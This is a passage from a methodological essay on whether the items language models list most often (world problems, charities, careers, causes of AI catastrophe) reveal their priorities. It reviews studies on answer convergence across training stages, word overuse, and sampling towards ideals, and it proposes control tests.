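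Since eight runs of one model aren't eight respondents, Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the models' top answer took 75% of their votes, while the people's top answer took 34% of theirs. Ninety-two percent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one participant had also given, but the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

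The comparison is loose. The participants listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one, and students in 2004 aren't representative of everyone whose writing the models learned from. Six categories were also worded differently for the models, which can change the answers. "Name a gemstone" produced "diamond" 30% of the time, but "a precious stone", the wording in the human study, produced it 88% of the time. Parikh reran those six categories on 44 models using the human study's wording.

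### When the common answers take over

Published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, show when these answers come to dominate. Parikh ran each of the 96 prompts 20 times on three models after each stage. The table gives the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models. Supervised fine-tuning is training on example answers.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
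|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in all three. The surprisal of OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 at that stage, then only to 2.15 by the end. As with "serendipity", some of this change reflects the model learning to answer questions at all.

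To separate the two effects, Parikh looked at the probabilities the models gave to about six common answers per category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with about 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the modal answer's share of the probability among these candidates rose from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning therefore mostly strengthened a preference the model had learned from its pretraining text, even though that preference didn't follow word frequency.

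Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this account by changing the fine-tuning examples. They trained a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the tuned model most often called it a river. In separate runs, they then added one metaphor comparing time to a river or one comparing it to a sandwich. When they fine-tuned all the model's parameters, the added river metaphor raised the share of river metaphors from 57% to 90%, but the added sandwich metaphor produced no sandwich metaphors. In a related test, the model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it.

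One example had a large effect on an answer the model already favoured and none on an answer it didn't, which is a problem for any baseline that adds up occurrences. Fortier and colleagues also mention a preliminary analysis where corpus frequency alone failed to predict how strongly a model's answers converge. They give no figures, and they state elsewhere that they did not directly analyse pretraining corpora, so the analysis adds little to the Census.

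A base model's favourite answer may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked for random numbers in 100 different ways. With one introductory phrase, a base model mostly chose 7, and with another it mostly chose 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrasing hardly mattered, and the model's choices closely matched one of the base model's existing patterns. Later training mostly concentrated the choices further. Similarly, for the metaphors, the image that dominated in the base model didn't always dominate after tuning.

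The size of the effect at each stage depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of OLMo 3 7B across 15 tasks. The version that learned from the reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and 4% during preference training. A version with more varied examples lost 38% and then 23%. They measured how much a model's answers differ from one another, not how closely they match other models' answers, but the two tend to be correlated in the Census. A tuned model will therefore probably give common answers more often than the base model used as its baseline, by an amount that varies with the training recipe.

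### Lists of words and animals

The Census collects one answer at a time, whereas a study of priorities would collect lists. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* comes closer with its phonemic fluency task. The human data come from an earlier experiment, in which 106 people said as many words beginning with F as they could in one minute. The researchers told 34 models, in 45 configurations, to answer as each person would, given that person's age, education and number of correct words.

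Frequency has a good chance of predicting answers in this task because the words' meanings hardly matter. Among people, word frequency had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of participants who said the word. For eleven model configurations that followed the requested lengths closely and produced at least 100 different words, the same correlation ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4o to 0.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most of the others between 0.30 and 0.43. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, word frequency accounts for only about 29% of the variation (0.54 squared). In eight of the eleven configurations, the age at which people typically learn a word correlated more strongly with the models' answers than its frequency did.

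Such large differences between models mean that a researcher can't estimate the baseline's slope on one model and use it for another. But the correlations may be too low, because the word frequencies come from film and television subtitles, which differ from training text, and each calculation covers only the words that the model produced. The models were also imitating particular people, so their lists may not show what they would recall when not imitating anyone.

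The models' lists were also more repetitive than the human ones. People produced 476 different words in total, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model in the analysis, produced 226. The study fitted a curve in which a word's count is proportional to 1 / r^α, where r is the word's rank. The exponent α was 0.89 for people and between 1.19 and 1.53 for the models. On those curves, the most common word appears about 8 times as often as the tenth most common in the human lists, and about 15 to 34 times as often in the models' lists.

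Earlier items in a list influence later ones, which also limits what frequency can predict. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from three models. Consecutive animals were more similar in meaning in the models' lists, which also covered a narrower range overall, and no temperature setting made the models match people on every measure. The study didn't test the effect of word frequency, but a model that tends to stay among similar animals may name a rare one because it resembles the animal before it.

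### Predicting the order but not the winner

A baseline can have a high rank correlation with a model's answers and still mispredict the most common one. Suppose six trees are ranked by word frequency, and a model names the third tree most often, followed by the first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The rank correlation is 0.83, slightly higher than the best overall figure for popularity judgements, even though the top-ranked tree is not the model's most common answer. If the model names the third tree in 95% of its answers, a baseline that orders the trees almost perfectly will still mispredict nearly all of those answers.

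The OLMo study and the Census also measured different things. Mozafari and colleagues compared some of the most frequent entities in their sample with some of the rarest, and asked about popularity, which frequency tracks closely. The Census compared words that the models plainly knew, and its question did not favour common ones. Parikh concludes that frequency helps determine which answers are available to a model, but that something else selects among them. Well-known world problems such as war, poverty and climate change are readily available, so frequency will probably explain only a modest part of the differences in how often a model names them.

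Lists may reduce the contrast, because a list of ten vegetables can include both carrots and potatoes. However, the Census suggests that models also agree on what comes second. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was "mustard" 91% of the time, and when they named a vegetable other than carrot, it was "broccoli" 83% of the time. A list of world problems could also contain the same few items in almost every run, with large residuals for several of them.

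Large residuals are therefore normal, even without a priority to produce them. In a category that matches the Census averages, the most common answer makes up 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected from frequency. The residual is 2.5 in log-odds, larger than the 2.0 for climate change in the invented example of the calculation. For "oak", the residual is 3.7 even when human answers are the baseline, since 95% of the models' answers were "oak" and only 31% of people named it first. This doesn't show that the models give oaks more weight than other trees when the two compete.

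A study of world problems can use such categories as controls. The researcher would ask the same model for ten trees and ten tools, calculate residuals in the same way, and see how large they are when nothing is at stake. If the residual for climate change falls within the range for trees and tools, its size gives no reason to think that the model prioritizes climate change. A residual well outside that range would be stronger evidence of a priority, although something else could still have produced it.

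## What besides priority can produce a residual

Whatever produces the large residuals for "oak" and "hammer" could also produce one for climate change or honesty. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may affect the same list. They should have different effects when the question, the audience or the stage of training changes, so researchers can test for most of them separately.

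### Typicality

A model may name an item often because it is a good example of its category. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Similarly, climate change affects every country, is getting worse, and is the subject of government summits, so it is probably a more typical world problem than antimicrobial resistance. Adjusting for text frequency would leave this effect in the residual.

To test whether typicality explains a residual, researchers can ask people how good an example of a world problem each item is, then add the ratings to the regression alongside frequency. If the residual for climate change mostly disappears, typicality is enough to explain it. But people may rate climate change as typical because they consider it serious, and then adjusting for the ratings would also remove some of the effect of priority.

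A second test keeps the item and changes the category. Climate change is a typical environmental problem, but a less typical cause of migration, threat to public health or reason for rising food prices. If its residual is large only on the list of environmental problems, typicality is the more likely explanation, because a priority for climate change should also raise its position on the other lists.

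### Conventions in the example answers

Developers train assistants on example answers, and someone asked to write an example list of global problems will probably write a conventional one. Counts of web text miss these examples. The examples may also have far more influence than their number suggests, as the single river metaphor did in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

With an open model, the researcher can search the post-training data for questions like the prompt and count the items in the answers. The researcher can also compare the residuals before and after the model is trained on those examples. In the Census, the base models already favoured most of the common answers, so a residual that appears only after this training would be unusual and would suggest that the examples produced it. The model might still have a priority, because it could have acquired one from the same examples.

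Changing the genre helps to separate a model's priorities from its list-writing habits. A habit of writing numbered lists in a certain way should weaken when the model writes a mayor's speech or a letter to a grandchild about the state of the world. The most direct test is to remove the relevant examples from the training data and train the model again, but few researchers outside the large developers can afford that for a model of useful size.

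### Wording that raters may reward

"Delve" is the best-known case of a language model using a word far more often than people do. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a mainly biomedical database, for words that became more common between 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 had increased significantly. They worked down from the largest increases, skipping words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones.

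They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its own summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. This comparison is stricter than a conditional baseline because both sets describe the same papers. Even so, the excess is not a reason to conclude that ChatGPT gives priority to delving.

The cause is harder to establish. Juzek and Ward found that the 21 words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the original training text is an unlikely source. They also tested the popular theory that "delve" came from human evaluators who speak Nigerian English or a similar variety. The words weren't especially common in any variety they examined, although most of their samples contained only about a million words.

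Juzek and Ward found some evidence that later training was responsible. They measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were about each word in the abstracts. The base model's uncertainty was 1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's, whereas the chat version's was 1.05 and 0.89. The two versions share an architecture, so fine-tuning or human feedback probably made the chat version better at predicting text like ChatGPT's. But the human and ChatGPT abstracts differ in many other ways, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the 21 words may not account for the difference in uncertainty.

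If the people who rate answers during post-training slightly prefer abstracts containing "intricate", the model will learn to use it more. Juzek and Ward tested this by showing online participants pairs of abstracts, one with the overused words and one without. The result was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve" in an opening sentence, perhaps because it was already well known as a sign of AI writing.

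Human feedback has remained the main suspected cause, and a follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, examines it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation from single words to a rhetorical figure in which the writer corrects a statement just made. It calls human feedback probably the decisive source, but describes this attribution as inferential because its own measurements don't compare a base model with its tuned version.

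Raters could affect lists of problems in the same way. If they prefer answers that mention "systemic inequality" because the phrase sounds thoughtful, the model would name inequality more often than frequency predicts, whether or not it would favour reducing inequality in a budget. To detect this, the researcher can calculate a separate residual for each name of an item before merging them. If "systemic inequality" has a residual but "the gap between rich and poor" does not, the residual is more likely to reflect wording. The researcher could also show raters pairs of lists that differ in one item, though a preference for one list might come from the raters' own priorities, which training could pass on to the model.

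### The audience the model assumes

The question "What are humanity's biggest problems?" doesn't specify who is asking or why. The model has to write for some audience, and which audience it writes for can affect the list, as the different answers for users with Democratic and Republican leanings showed. Juzek and Ward describe a similar possibility for "delve", which they call context priming, where a request for scientific writing may be enough to make certain words more likely. A question about humanity's biggest problems may also resemble an essay assignment and lead the model to list what a teacher would expect.

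Leaving out information about the user doesn't solve this, because the model's default assumption about the audience still applies. The researcher can instead state the audience and vary it, for example by requesting the list for a finance minister, a class of ten-year-olds or a farmers' association. A residual that is positive for every audience is better evidence of a priority than one that depends on the audience.

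The model's list may also reflect public opinion. The researcher can ask the model separately which problems most people would name and which problems should receive more money. If the original list closely matches the first answer and differs from the second, it is probably an estimate of what people say.

### Omission of the obvious

People often leave out what everyone already knows. If asked for the most important values, few would think to say "not killing people", though nearly all would give it more weight than punctuality or even honesty in a conflict. A model that learned from their answers might leave it out too. That value would then have a strongly negative residual, even though the model might hardly ever sacrifice it.

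The answers to "Name a country" may be an example of omission. The models almost never named the United States, although it was the most common first answer among the American students. The counts are consistent with the models avoiding it because it seemed too obvious, and also with their developers having discouraged them from treating it as the default.

To test whether the model omits items because they seem obvious, the researcher can add "Include answers that seem too obvious to mention" to the prompt. An item that appears only with this instruction was already available to the model. The instruction could also add trivial items, so it's worth showing the model a fixed list afterwards and asking which entries are among the most important.

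### The "most important problem" in surveys

Survey researchers encountered several of these difficulties long before language models. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005), Wlezien argues that asking people for the "most important problem" mixes how important an issue is to them with how much of a problem it currently is. Someone who cares most about the economy may name crime during a boom, even though the economy is as important to them as before.

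The same ambiguity affects a model's list. A model might give great weight to preventing nuclear accidents but leave them out because it treats the risk as well controlled. It might also name a conflict only because the fighting was getting worse when the model's training data ended. The researcher can separate the two meanings by asking, in different conversations, which issues matter most and which are in the worst condition. If an item has a positive residual only for the second question, the residual may reflect the model's view of current events.

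People can regard a threat as serious without having it in mind when an interviewer calls. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined why relatively few Americans named nuclear war in answer to open questions about important problems, although many more chose it when the question listed it as an option. The list may also have exaggerated people's concern by reminding them of nuclear war, so neither format can be taken as the true measure.

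The equivalent test for a model compares the problems it names freely with how it ranks a fixed list. If a model rarely names nuclear war but ranks it near the top of the list, the negative residual for nuclear war is weak evidence that the model gives it little weight. Unlike the survey respondents, a model can answer each question in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other.

### What people think of first

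Research on how people generate options suggests that what comes to mind depends on how good something is as well as how common it is. If so, the residual left after adjusting for frequency would be a measure of value.

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Comes to Mind?* with an invented activity called flubbing. They assigned 1,200 participants to six conditions and showed each participant 100 amounts of flubbing, in minutes, each with a health grade. The best grades went to the lowest amounts in some conditions, to the highest in others, and to 50 minutes in the rest. Participants then reported the first number of minutes that came to mind.

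When the ideal was low or high, that number differed significantly from the participants' own estimates of the average. When the ideal was 50 minutes, close to the middle of the range, there was no significant difference. The model that fitted the answers best multiplied frequency by a function of value:

probability of coming to mind ∝ frequency × exp(value)

Taking logarithms gives

ln(probability) = ln(frequency) + value + constant

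If language models worked like this, subtracting log frequency would leave exactly the value of an item. This is probably the best theoretical argument for frequency-adjusted recall. The equation for post-training has the same form, with a tuned model's log probability equal to the base model's plus a multiple of the reward.

The argument is easier to apply to values than to problems. It is easy to imagine an ideal amount of exercise or honesty, but the ideal amount of war is zero. A pull towards the ideal could make a model describe the world as more peaceful than it is, which would lower the residual for war. It could equally make the model name war as the problem most worth solving, which would raise the residual.

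### The theory that models sample towards an ideal

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model's sampled answers similarly have a descriptive part, which reflects what is statistically common, and a prescriptive part, which reflects what the model treats as ideal.

To test it, they ask the model three separate questions about a quantity, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. The first asks for the average (A), the second for the ideal (I) and the third simply for a number, which they treat as a sample (S). They then calculate

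α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

Here sign(A − I) is 1 if the ideal is below the average and −1 if it is above, so a positive α means that the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between A and I puts different quantities on a common scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal.

In an early version of the work, GPT-4's samples shifted towards the ideal in 24 of 36 categories (p = 0.033). This p-value is one-sided and equals the probability of getting at least 24 heads in 36 tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided value, which allows for a shift in either direction, is 0.065.

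The individual answers raise a more serious doubt. The table gives six of them, with α calculated from the formula.

| Category | Average | Ideal | Sample | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 | 2,396.30 |
| Hours of TV in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 0.11 |
| Cups of coffee in a day | 1.85 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 0.67 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 | −4.20 |
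| Servings of fruit and vegetables in a month | 69.93 | 108.00 | 18.00 | −51.93 |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0.00 | 3.80 | −3.25 |

GPT-4's answer of 3.7 calories a day is not a plausible ideal, but it counts in favour of the theory because both it and the ideal are below the average. Of the 36 average samples, 24 lie between 2.5 and 4, regardless of category, so GPT-4 may have been giving a small default number.

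A tendency to answer with a default number, such as 3, would explain GPT-4's results at least as well as the theory does. The ideal is below the average in 30 of the 36 categories, so low answers usually count as successes. A program that always answered "3" would succeed in 26 categories, two more than GPT-4. GPT-4's samples are on the same side of the average as 3 in 34 categories, and on the same side as the ideal in 24. They are above the average in all eight categories where the average is below 3, even when the ideal is zero, as it is for computer crashes.

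Categories whose ideal is above the average test the theory better, because a small default number usually works against it there. GPT-4's samples moved towards the ideal in only two of these six categories, coffee and laundry, and both have averages of about 2. Bear and colleagues' human participants, who answered similar questions, gave samples that moved up in six of the seven categories with a higher ideal. Their samples were 7.32 hours for sleep and 1,859 for calories, so their answers clearly depended on the category.

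Lowering the temperature made the pattern more obvious. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4's sample was always between 2 and 4, and it was exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 categories. One possible reason is that the model controlled single random draws poorly, even though it gave sensible averages. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this kind of gap and attributes it to post-training for instruction following. A similar failure in free recall could lead a model to name one problem in nearly every list, even if it would estimate, when asked, that many reasonable lists leave that problem out.

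The wording of the questions may have contributed too. The prompts for these categories ask for the average number of hours of television "a person watches", but the prompts for the sample and the ideal say "for a person to watch". The second wording sounds more like a request for advice, which could push the sample towards the ideal even if the model has no general tendency to sample that way.

### Whether the larger experiments answer the objection

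Sivaprasad and colleagues extended the work and published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. The experiment most relevant to the objection is modelled on the flubbing study and uses an invented hobby, "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 a set of 100 glubbing times, averaging about 45 hours, each with a grade. They then asked it to pick a sample number, and repeated this 100 times for each grading scheme.

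The samples averaged 46.7 when higher numbers received better grades, 36.5 when lower numbers did, and 44.95 when the numbers nearest the mean received the best grades. With no grades or random grades, the samples didn't differ significantly from the numbers in the prompt. Neither a default near 3 nor a general tendency to answer low can explain these results.

Further runs support this conclusion. When the hours in the prompt averaged 245, the samples averaged 261 with a high ideal and 241 with a low one. When the model was told not to pick numbers higher than was likely, its samples still averaged 47.0, against a reported average of 44.5.

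However, the prompts in these experiments state what is ideal. Besides the grades, the full prompt for the high ideal states that doctors advise patients to glub as much as possible, while the one for the low ideal warns of serious health risks. The neutral prompt contains no medical advice. GPT-4 may have treated the request for a number partly as a request for a recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that a stated ideal can influence a sample, but not that an unstated ideal affects an ordinary answer, which is the evidence needed to study priorities.

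The result also varied between models. Samples from Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 shifted significantly towards the ideal, whether it was high or low. Mixtral's samples shifted upward in both cases, averaging 54.2 with a high ideal and 46.9 with a low one, compared with reported averages of about 45. The theory predicts a downward shift with a low ideal, but Mixtral's upward shift in that case was statistically significant.

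For ideals that the model learned in training, the main evidence is a larger set of 500 real quantities in ten domains, from school bullying to international conflicts. The prompts failed for 10 of them, and the average and ideal were equal for 46. In the remaining 444, GPT-4's sample fell on the ideal side 304 times, or 68%. This is very unlikely to be chance, but GPT-4 could produce the same result by defaulting to a small number if most of the ideals are below the average. Separate counts for ideals above the average and ideals below it could rule this out, but the total of 304 combines them.

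A study of recovery times gives the theory a little more support. GPT-4, acting as a doctor, estimated recovery times in weeks for 35 sets of symptoms, and its sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 26. The samples varied sensibly, from about 2 weeks for a mild fever with a rash to 12 weeks for tremors and stiffness. In the four listed cases where the ideal was longer than the average, the sample was also longer than the average.

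But many of the shifts are small, and rounding might explain some of them. Most of the averages end in .5, perhaps because GPT-4 gave ranges such as "10 to 11 weeks" and the researchers used the midpoint. The ideals and samples are more often whole numbers. If the average is 10.5 and the ideal and sample are both 10, the result counts as a shift towards the ideal.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also ran the test of real quantities on several base models and their tuned versions. In every pair, the tuned version had a higher share of samples on the ideal side.

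| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the tendency comes mainly from pretraining and that later training strengthens it. That fits the pattern in the Census, but a default number could also come from pretraining and become more common after tuning. In their online summary, they still list the origin of the ideals as an open question.

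Their comparison with people has the same weakness. On the common scale, the shifts in GPT-4's samples had almost no correlation with those of people (−0.02), which they take as a sign that its ideals differ from human ones. Some of its stated ideals do differ. For example, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal share of high-school students who drink, while people's answers averaged 13.7%. But if most of GPT-4's samples are close to 3 whatever the question, its shifts would be uncorrelated with people's even if it had the same ideals.

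The theory may also explain part of typicality. GPT-4 rated short descriptions of teachers, dogs, grandmothers and other categories for how average, how ideal and how good an example each was. In 39 of 46 cases, the good-example rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal rating. Descriptions of high-school teachers, for instance, scored 2.75 as average, 3.66 as ideal and 3.86 as good examples. Because these are ratings, a default number in open answers can't explain them. Adjusting a residual for typicality could therefore remove part of any influence the ideal has on it.

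### Why value in recall may still not be priority

Even if a residual reflects some value, it may still be the wrong kind. In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues found that people think of options that have generally been good in the past, even when past success is irrelevant to the decision. They then compare those few options by how well each would work now. Someone planning dinner for a guest with a nut allergy may first think of a favourite dish that contains almonds, then reject it.

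A language model may not work the same way, but the distinction applies to any system that both lists and chooses. "Honesty" might appear in nearly every list of values because it is a good answer to many questions about character. That would make it easy to retrieve, but it wouldn't determine whether the model would disclose a friend's illness if an employer asked. A residual could therefore measure general value accurately and still fail to predict that choice.

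To check whether the model is relying on general associations, the researcher can ask questions for which a usually good answer is a poor one. For example, they could ask which problems a village council could best reduce with $10,000. Climate change is widely seen as worth tackling, but $10,000 would barely affect it, while it could repair a well or pay for vaccinations. If the model still lists climate change first, its lists probably depend more on general associations than on the decision described. If it drops climate change, the original residual may still reflect the value the model places on it, but that value would depend on the circumstances.

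## What models list as problems, risks and values

Few studies report what models name when asked about problems, careers, risks or values, and most are small. None subtracts a baseline for how often each item appears in text. The studies show how much the answers depend on the question and the presumed reader. They also show what a researcher would have to count before treating a frequent answer as a priority.

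### The world's three biggest problems

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, "What are the 3 biggest problems in the world?" as five kinds of user. ChatGPT had no information about the first. For each of the other four, it had the user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, which matched either Republican or Democratic views. The opinions came from either custom instructions, which a user writes in a settings box, or ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. None of the opinions was about climate, poverty or war.

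| User | First problem | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | climate change and environmental degradation | global inequality | conflict |
| Democratic, memory | climate change and environmental degradation | global inequality and poverty | conflict |
| Democratic, instructions | climate change | global inequality | authoritarianism and democratic backsliding |
| Republican, memory | conflict | economic inequality | environmental degradation |
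| Republican, instructions | geopolitical conflict and instability | economic inequality and instability | technological disruption and misinformation |

Inequality came second in all five answers, while climate change ranged from first place to absent. Pooling the answers would hide this difference. The fourth answer's entry on "environmental degradation" also discussed climate change, and if it counts as climate change, both items have a pooled Smith's S of 0.67. A study should therefore score each audience separately.

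Because each list has only three places, an item can also gain one when another drops out, without the model giving it any more weight. Technological disruption appeared only in the list that left out the environment, and authoritarianism only in the list that left out war.

Overall text frequency can't explain these changes, because GPT-4o's training text was the same whoever was asking. To interpret the Republican and Democratic answers, a researcher would need to count how often each item appears in lists of world problems written for Republican readers, and do the same for Democratic readers. If GPT-4o's lists matched those counts, it was probably fitting its answer to the reader, and the lists would be weak evidence of which problem it would favour in a budget.

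The answer for the user without a profile should be compared with how often each problem appears in general lists of world problems. Across all eight questions in the study, the answers for this user shared the most words with those for the Democratic user with custom instructions. The study connects this with earlier evidence that ChatGPT leans left. But most published lists of world problems may put climate change first, in which case a model with no political leaning would do so too.

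Word overlap is also a poor substitute for coding the items. The study measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. On this question, the answers for the user without a profile and the Democratic user with memory named the same three problems in the same order, but their overlap was 0.25. The answer for the Democratic user with instructions listed authoritarianism instead of conflict, yet its overlap with the answer for the user without a profile was higher, at 0.36.

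The main weakness is that each user received only one answer to this question. When the researchers asked for three news stories on two different days, even the same user got mostly different stories. Lists of world problems are probably more stable, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the table reflects politics rather than chance. News may affect these lists too. The first user's answer and both memory-based answers gave Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan as examples of conflict, so conflict's place in the lists may partly reflect how bad those wars were when the training data ended. Surveys about the "most important problem" have the same ambiguity.

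An answer in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper about a training method, also begins its list of humanity's most pressing issues with "Climate Change and Environmental Degradation". This is only one answer, but the identical heading suggests a stock phrase. A researcher should count how often the whole phrase appears in the corpus, as well as each of its two terms.

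Wigler and Tsfasman used a design closer to what frequency-adjusted recall requires. In one question, they asked models to rank up to 25 concerns about the wellbeing of individuals and local communities. In another, they told models to set aside climate change, economic inequality and political polarization, then asked what people suffer from day to day. Asking both is a good way to separate the items a model lists by default from those it lists when the usual answers are excluded.

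They also measured the share of listed concepts that were close in meaning to words in the question. This share was 78.3% when they asked models to describe their own processing and supplied terms such as "noticing" and "effort", and 4.4% when they left those terms out. A question about "vulnerabilities" could similarly produce more answers about vulnerable people, regardless of the corpus or the model's priorities, so this effect is worth checking for before calculating any baseline.

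### Where to give money and which job to take

The informal test of where models would give money, run on 9 May 2026, also asked about careers. Ten configurations of seven models answered each question once. The first question was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The second was "What are the best jobs for a person to take, morally speaking?", with an instruction to pick an answer even though people disagree. Without that instruction, the models usually avoided concrete advice.

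The table shows how many of the ten answers listed each cause and how many put it first or second, counting ties for second place.

| Cause | Money: listed | Money: first or second | Jobs: listed | Jobs: first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| AI risk | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Animal welfare | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the ten answers about jobs also recommended "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income. The phrase comes from effective altruism and is probably rare in ordinary career advice, so a marginal baseline would leave it with a large positive residual.

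Global health dominated the models' answers about money, while AI risk dominated the same models' answers about jobs. The marginal frequency of "AI risk" is the same for both questions, so it can't explain the difference. Conditional frequency might, because the test's author describes donating to global health while working on existential risks as a fairly mainstream position among effective altruists. The models may have reproduced the movement's advice on each subject. They may also treat money and labour as useful for different causes, in which case their priorities depend on which resource is being allocated.

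One commenter objected that people seldom discuss where to give or which job is most moral without already having a cause in mind, and that those who do are often effective altruists. If so, the models may just be giving the most common answer to an unusual question, and a baseline conditioned on the question would leave little or no residual.

The author replied that the questions did not require an impartial answer. A model could have given its money to something connected with AI because it is an AI, or to a cause that its developer's owners care about. A personal story in the prompt might well make the answers less impartial, and a request to do the most good would make them more impartial. The author found it interesting that the models chose a fairly impartial answer when the prompt contained neither.

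The reply shows that other answers were possible, but not that they were common in the text the models learned from, so it does not answer the objection. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to collect passages that begin by discussing giving without naming a cause, then count how many go on to recommend each cause.

Several rewordings that the commenters tried give some indication of what such a count might explain. The commenter who raised the objection wrote a message from a parent who had taken a child to hospital and wanted to help families with fewer options. In a couple of attempts, Gemini's replies contained nothing resembling effective altruism. This would be expected if the objection is right, since most text about helping sick children comes from outside effective altruism. But the message also suggests a charitable cause, so a model that prioritized global health might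 still answer the parent by discussing that cause.

Questions about religious giving are a harder test of the objection, because religious communities have written about the subject for centuries. Another commenter asked Claude and ChatGPT about tzedakah, the Jewish obligation to give, without mentioning effective altruism. Claude suggested giving mainly to the community and reserving a meaningful share for high-impact global charities. ChatGPT listed such charities as one of six options. The commenter estimated that about one paragraph in six of a typical reply reflected effective altruism. That seems high compared with how often effective altruism appears in text about tzedakah, but nobody counted, and effective altruists have also written about religious giving.

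The words "morally speaking" in the career question might also have pushed the answers towards effective altruism. The author also asked which career would help other people most or make the world a better place, and the answers were about as close to effective altruism as before. Those versions may favour the movement even more, since they are about consequences.

The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked the models about money in her own words. ChatGPT and Claude still drew on effective altruism, but Gemini did not, and the three answers reflected effective altruism less than the original ones. Her wording was different, she used the free versions of the models, and they may have had different information about her, so it is unclear from this test which of these differences mattered.

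Personal settings probably don't explain the original result. Commenters pointed out that a private chat can still include a user's custom instructions, and the author thought being in the San Francisco Bay Area might also have influenced the models. Another commenter repeated the question about money through OpenRouter, which connects to many models without those settings, and found the same pattern. Asking in French and Spanish changed little in a brief trial, although the answers varied noticeably between attempts. Several Chinese models also recommended the movement's charities when asked in English.

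In another trial, which was closer to a choice task, a commenter asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral to distribute a million dollars, and none gave anything to animals. Treating "effective altruism" as one item can therefore be misleading, because a model can favour some of the movement's causes and neglect others.

The author later added that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than they first seemed. A proper study would therefore need to run many wordings many times, as well as use the conditional count. For careers, it should also measure how often the same models bring up AI in advice on other subjects. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* found that language models often recommend AI without being prompted, so part of the high rank for AI risk might reflect a general tendency to mention AI.

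### What could cause an AI catastrophe

In the largest study of models' answers about AI risk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model also had to choose which of four supplied causes would most likely be the main one if this happened: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures, or "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI. Kauk asked the question five times at every reasoning setting each model offered.

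At the models' default settings, 88% of the answers named loss of control. Another 10% named an AI race, 1% named organisational failures, and less than 1% named malicious use. Loss of control was the usual answer for 221 of the 241 models.

The prompt named, defined and illustrated all four options, so these figures don't show what models would list unprompted. A model that would have listed misinformation or unemployment instead could not do so, and organisational failures were offered even to models that would never have mentioned them. The question may also have favoured loss of control by asking about humanity's "disempowerment", which is close in meaning. It also asked what would most likely cause one extreme outcome, so a model could choose loss of control and still give more weight to a less extreme risk that it rated much more likely.

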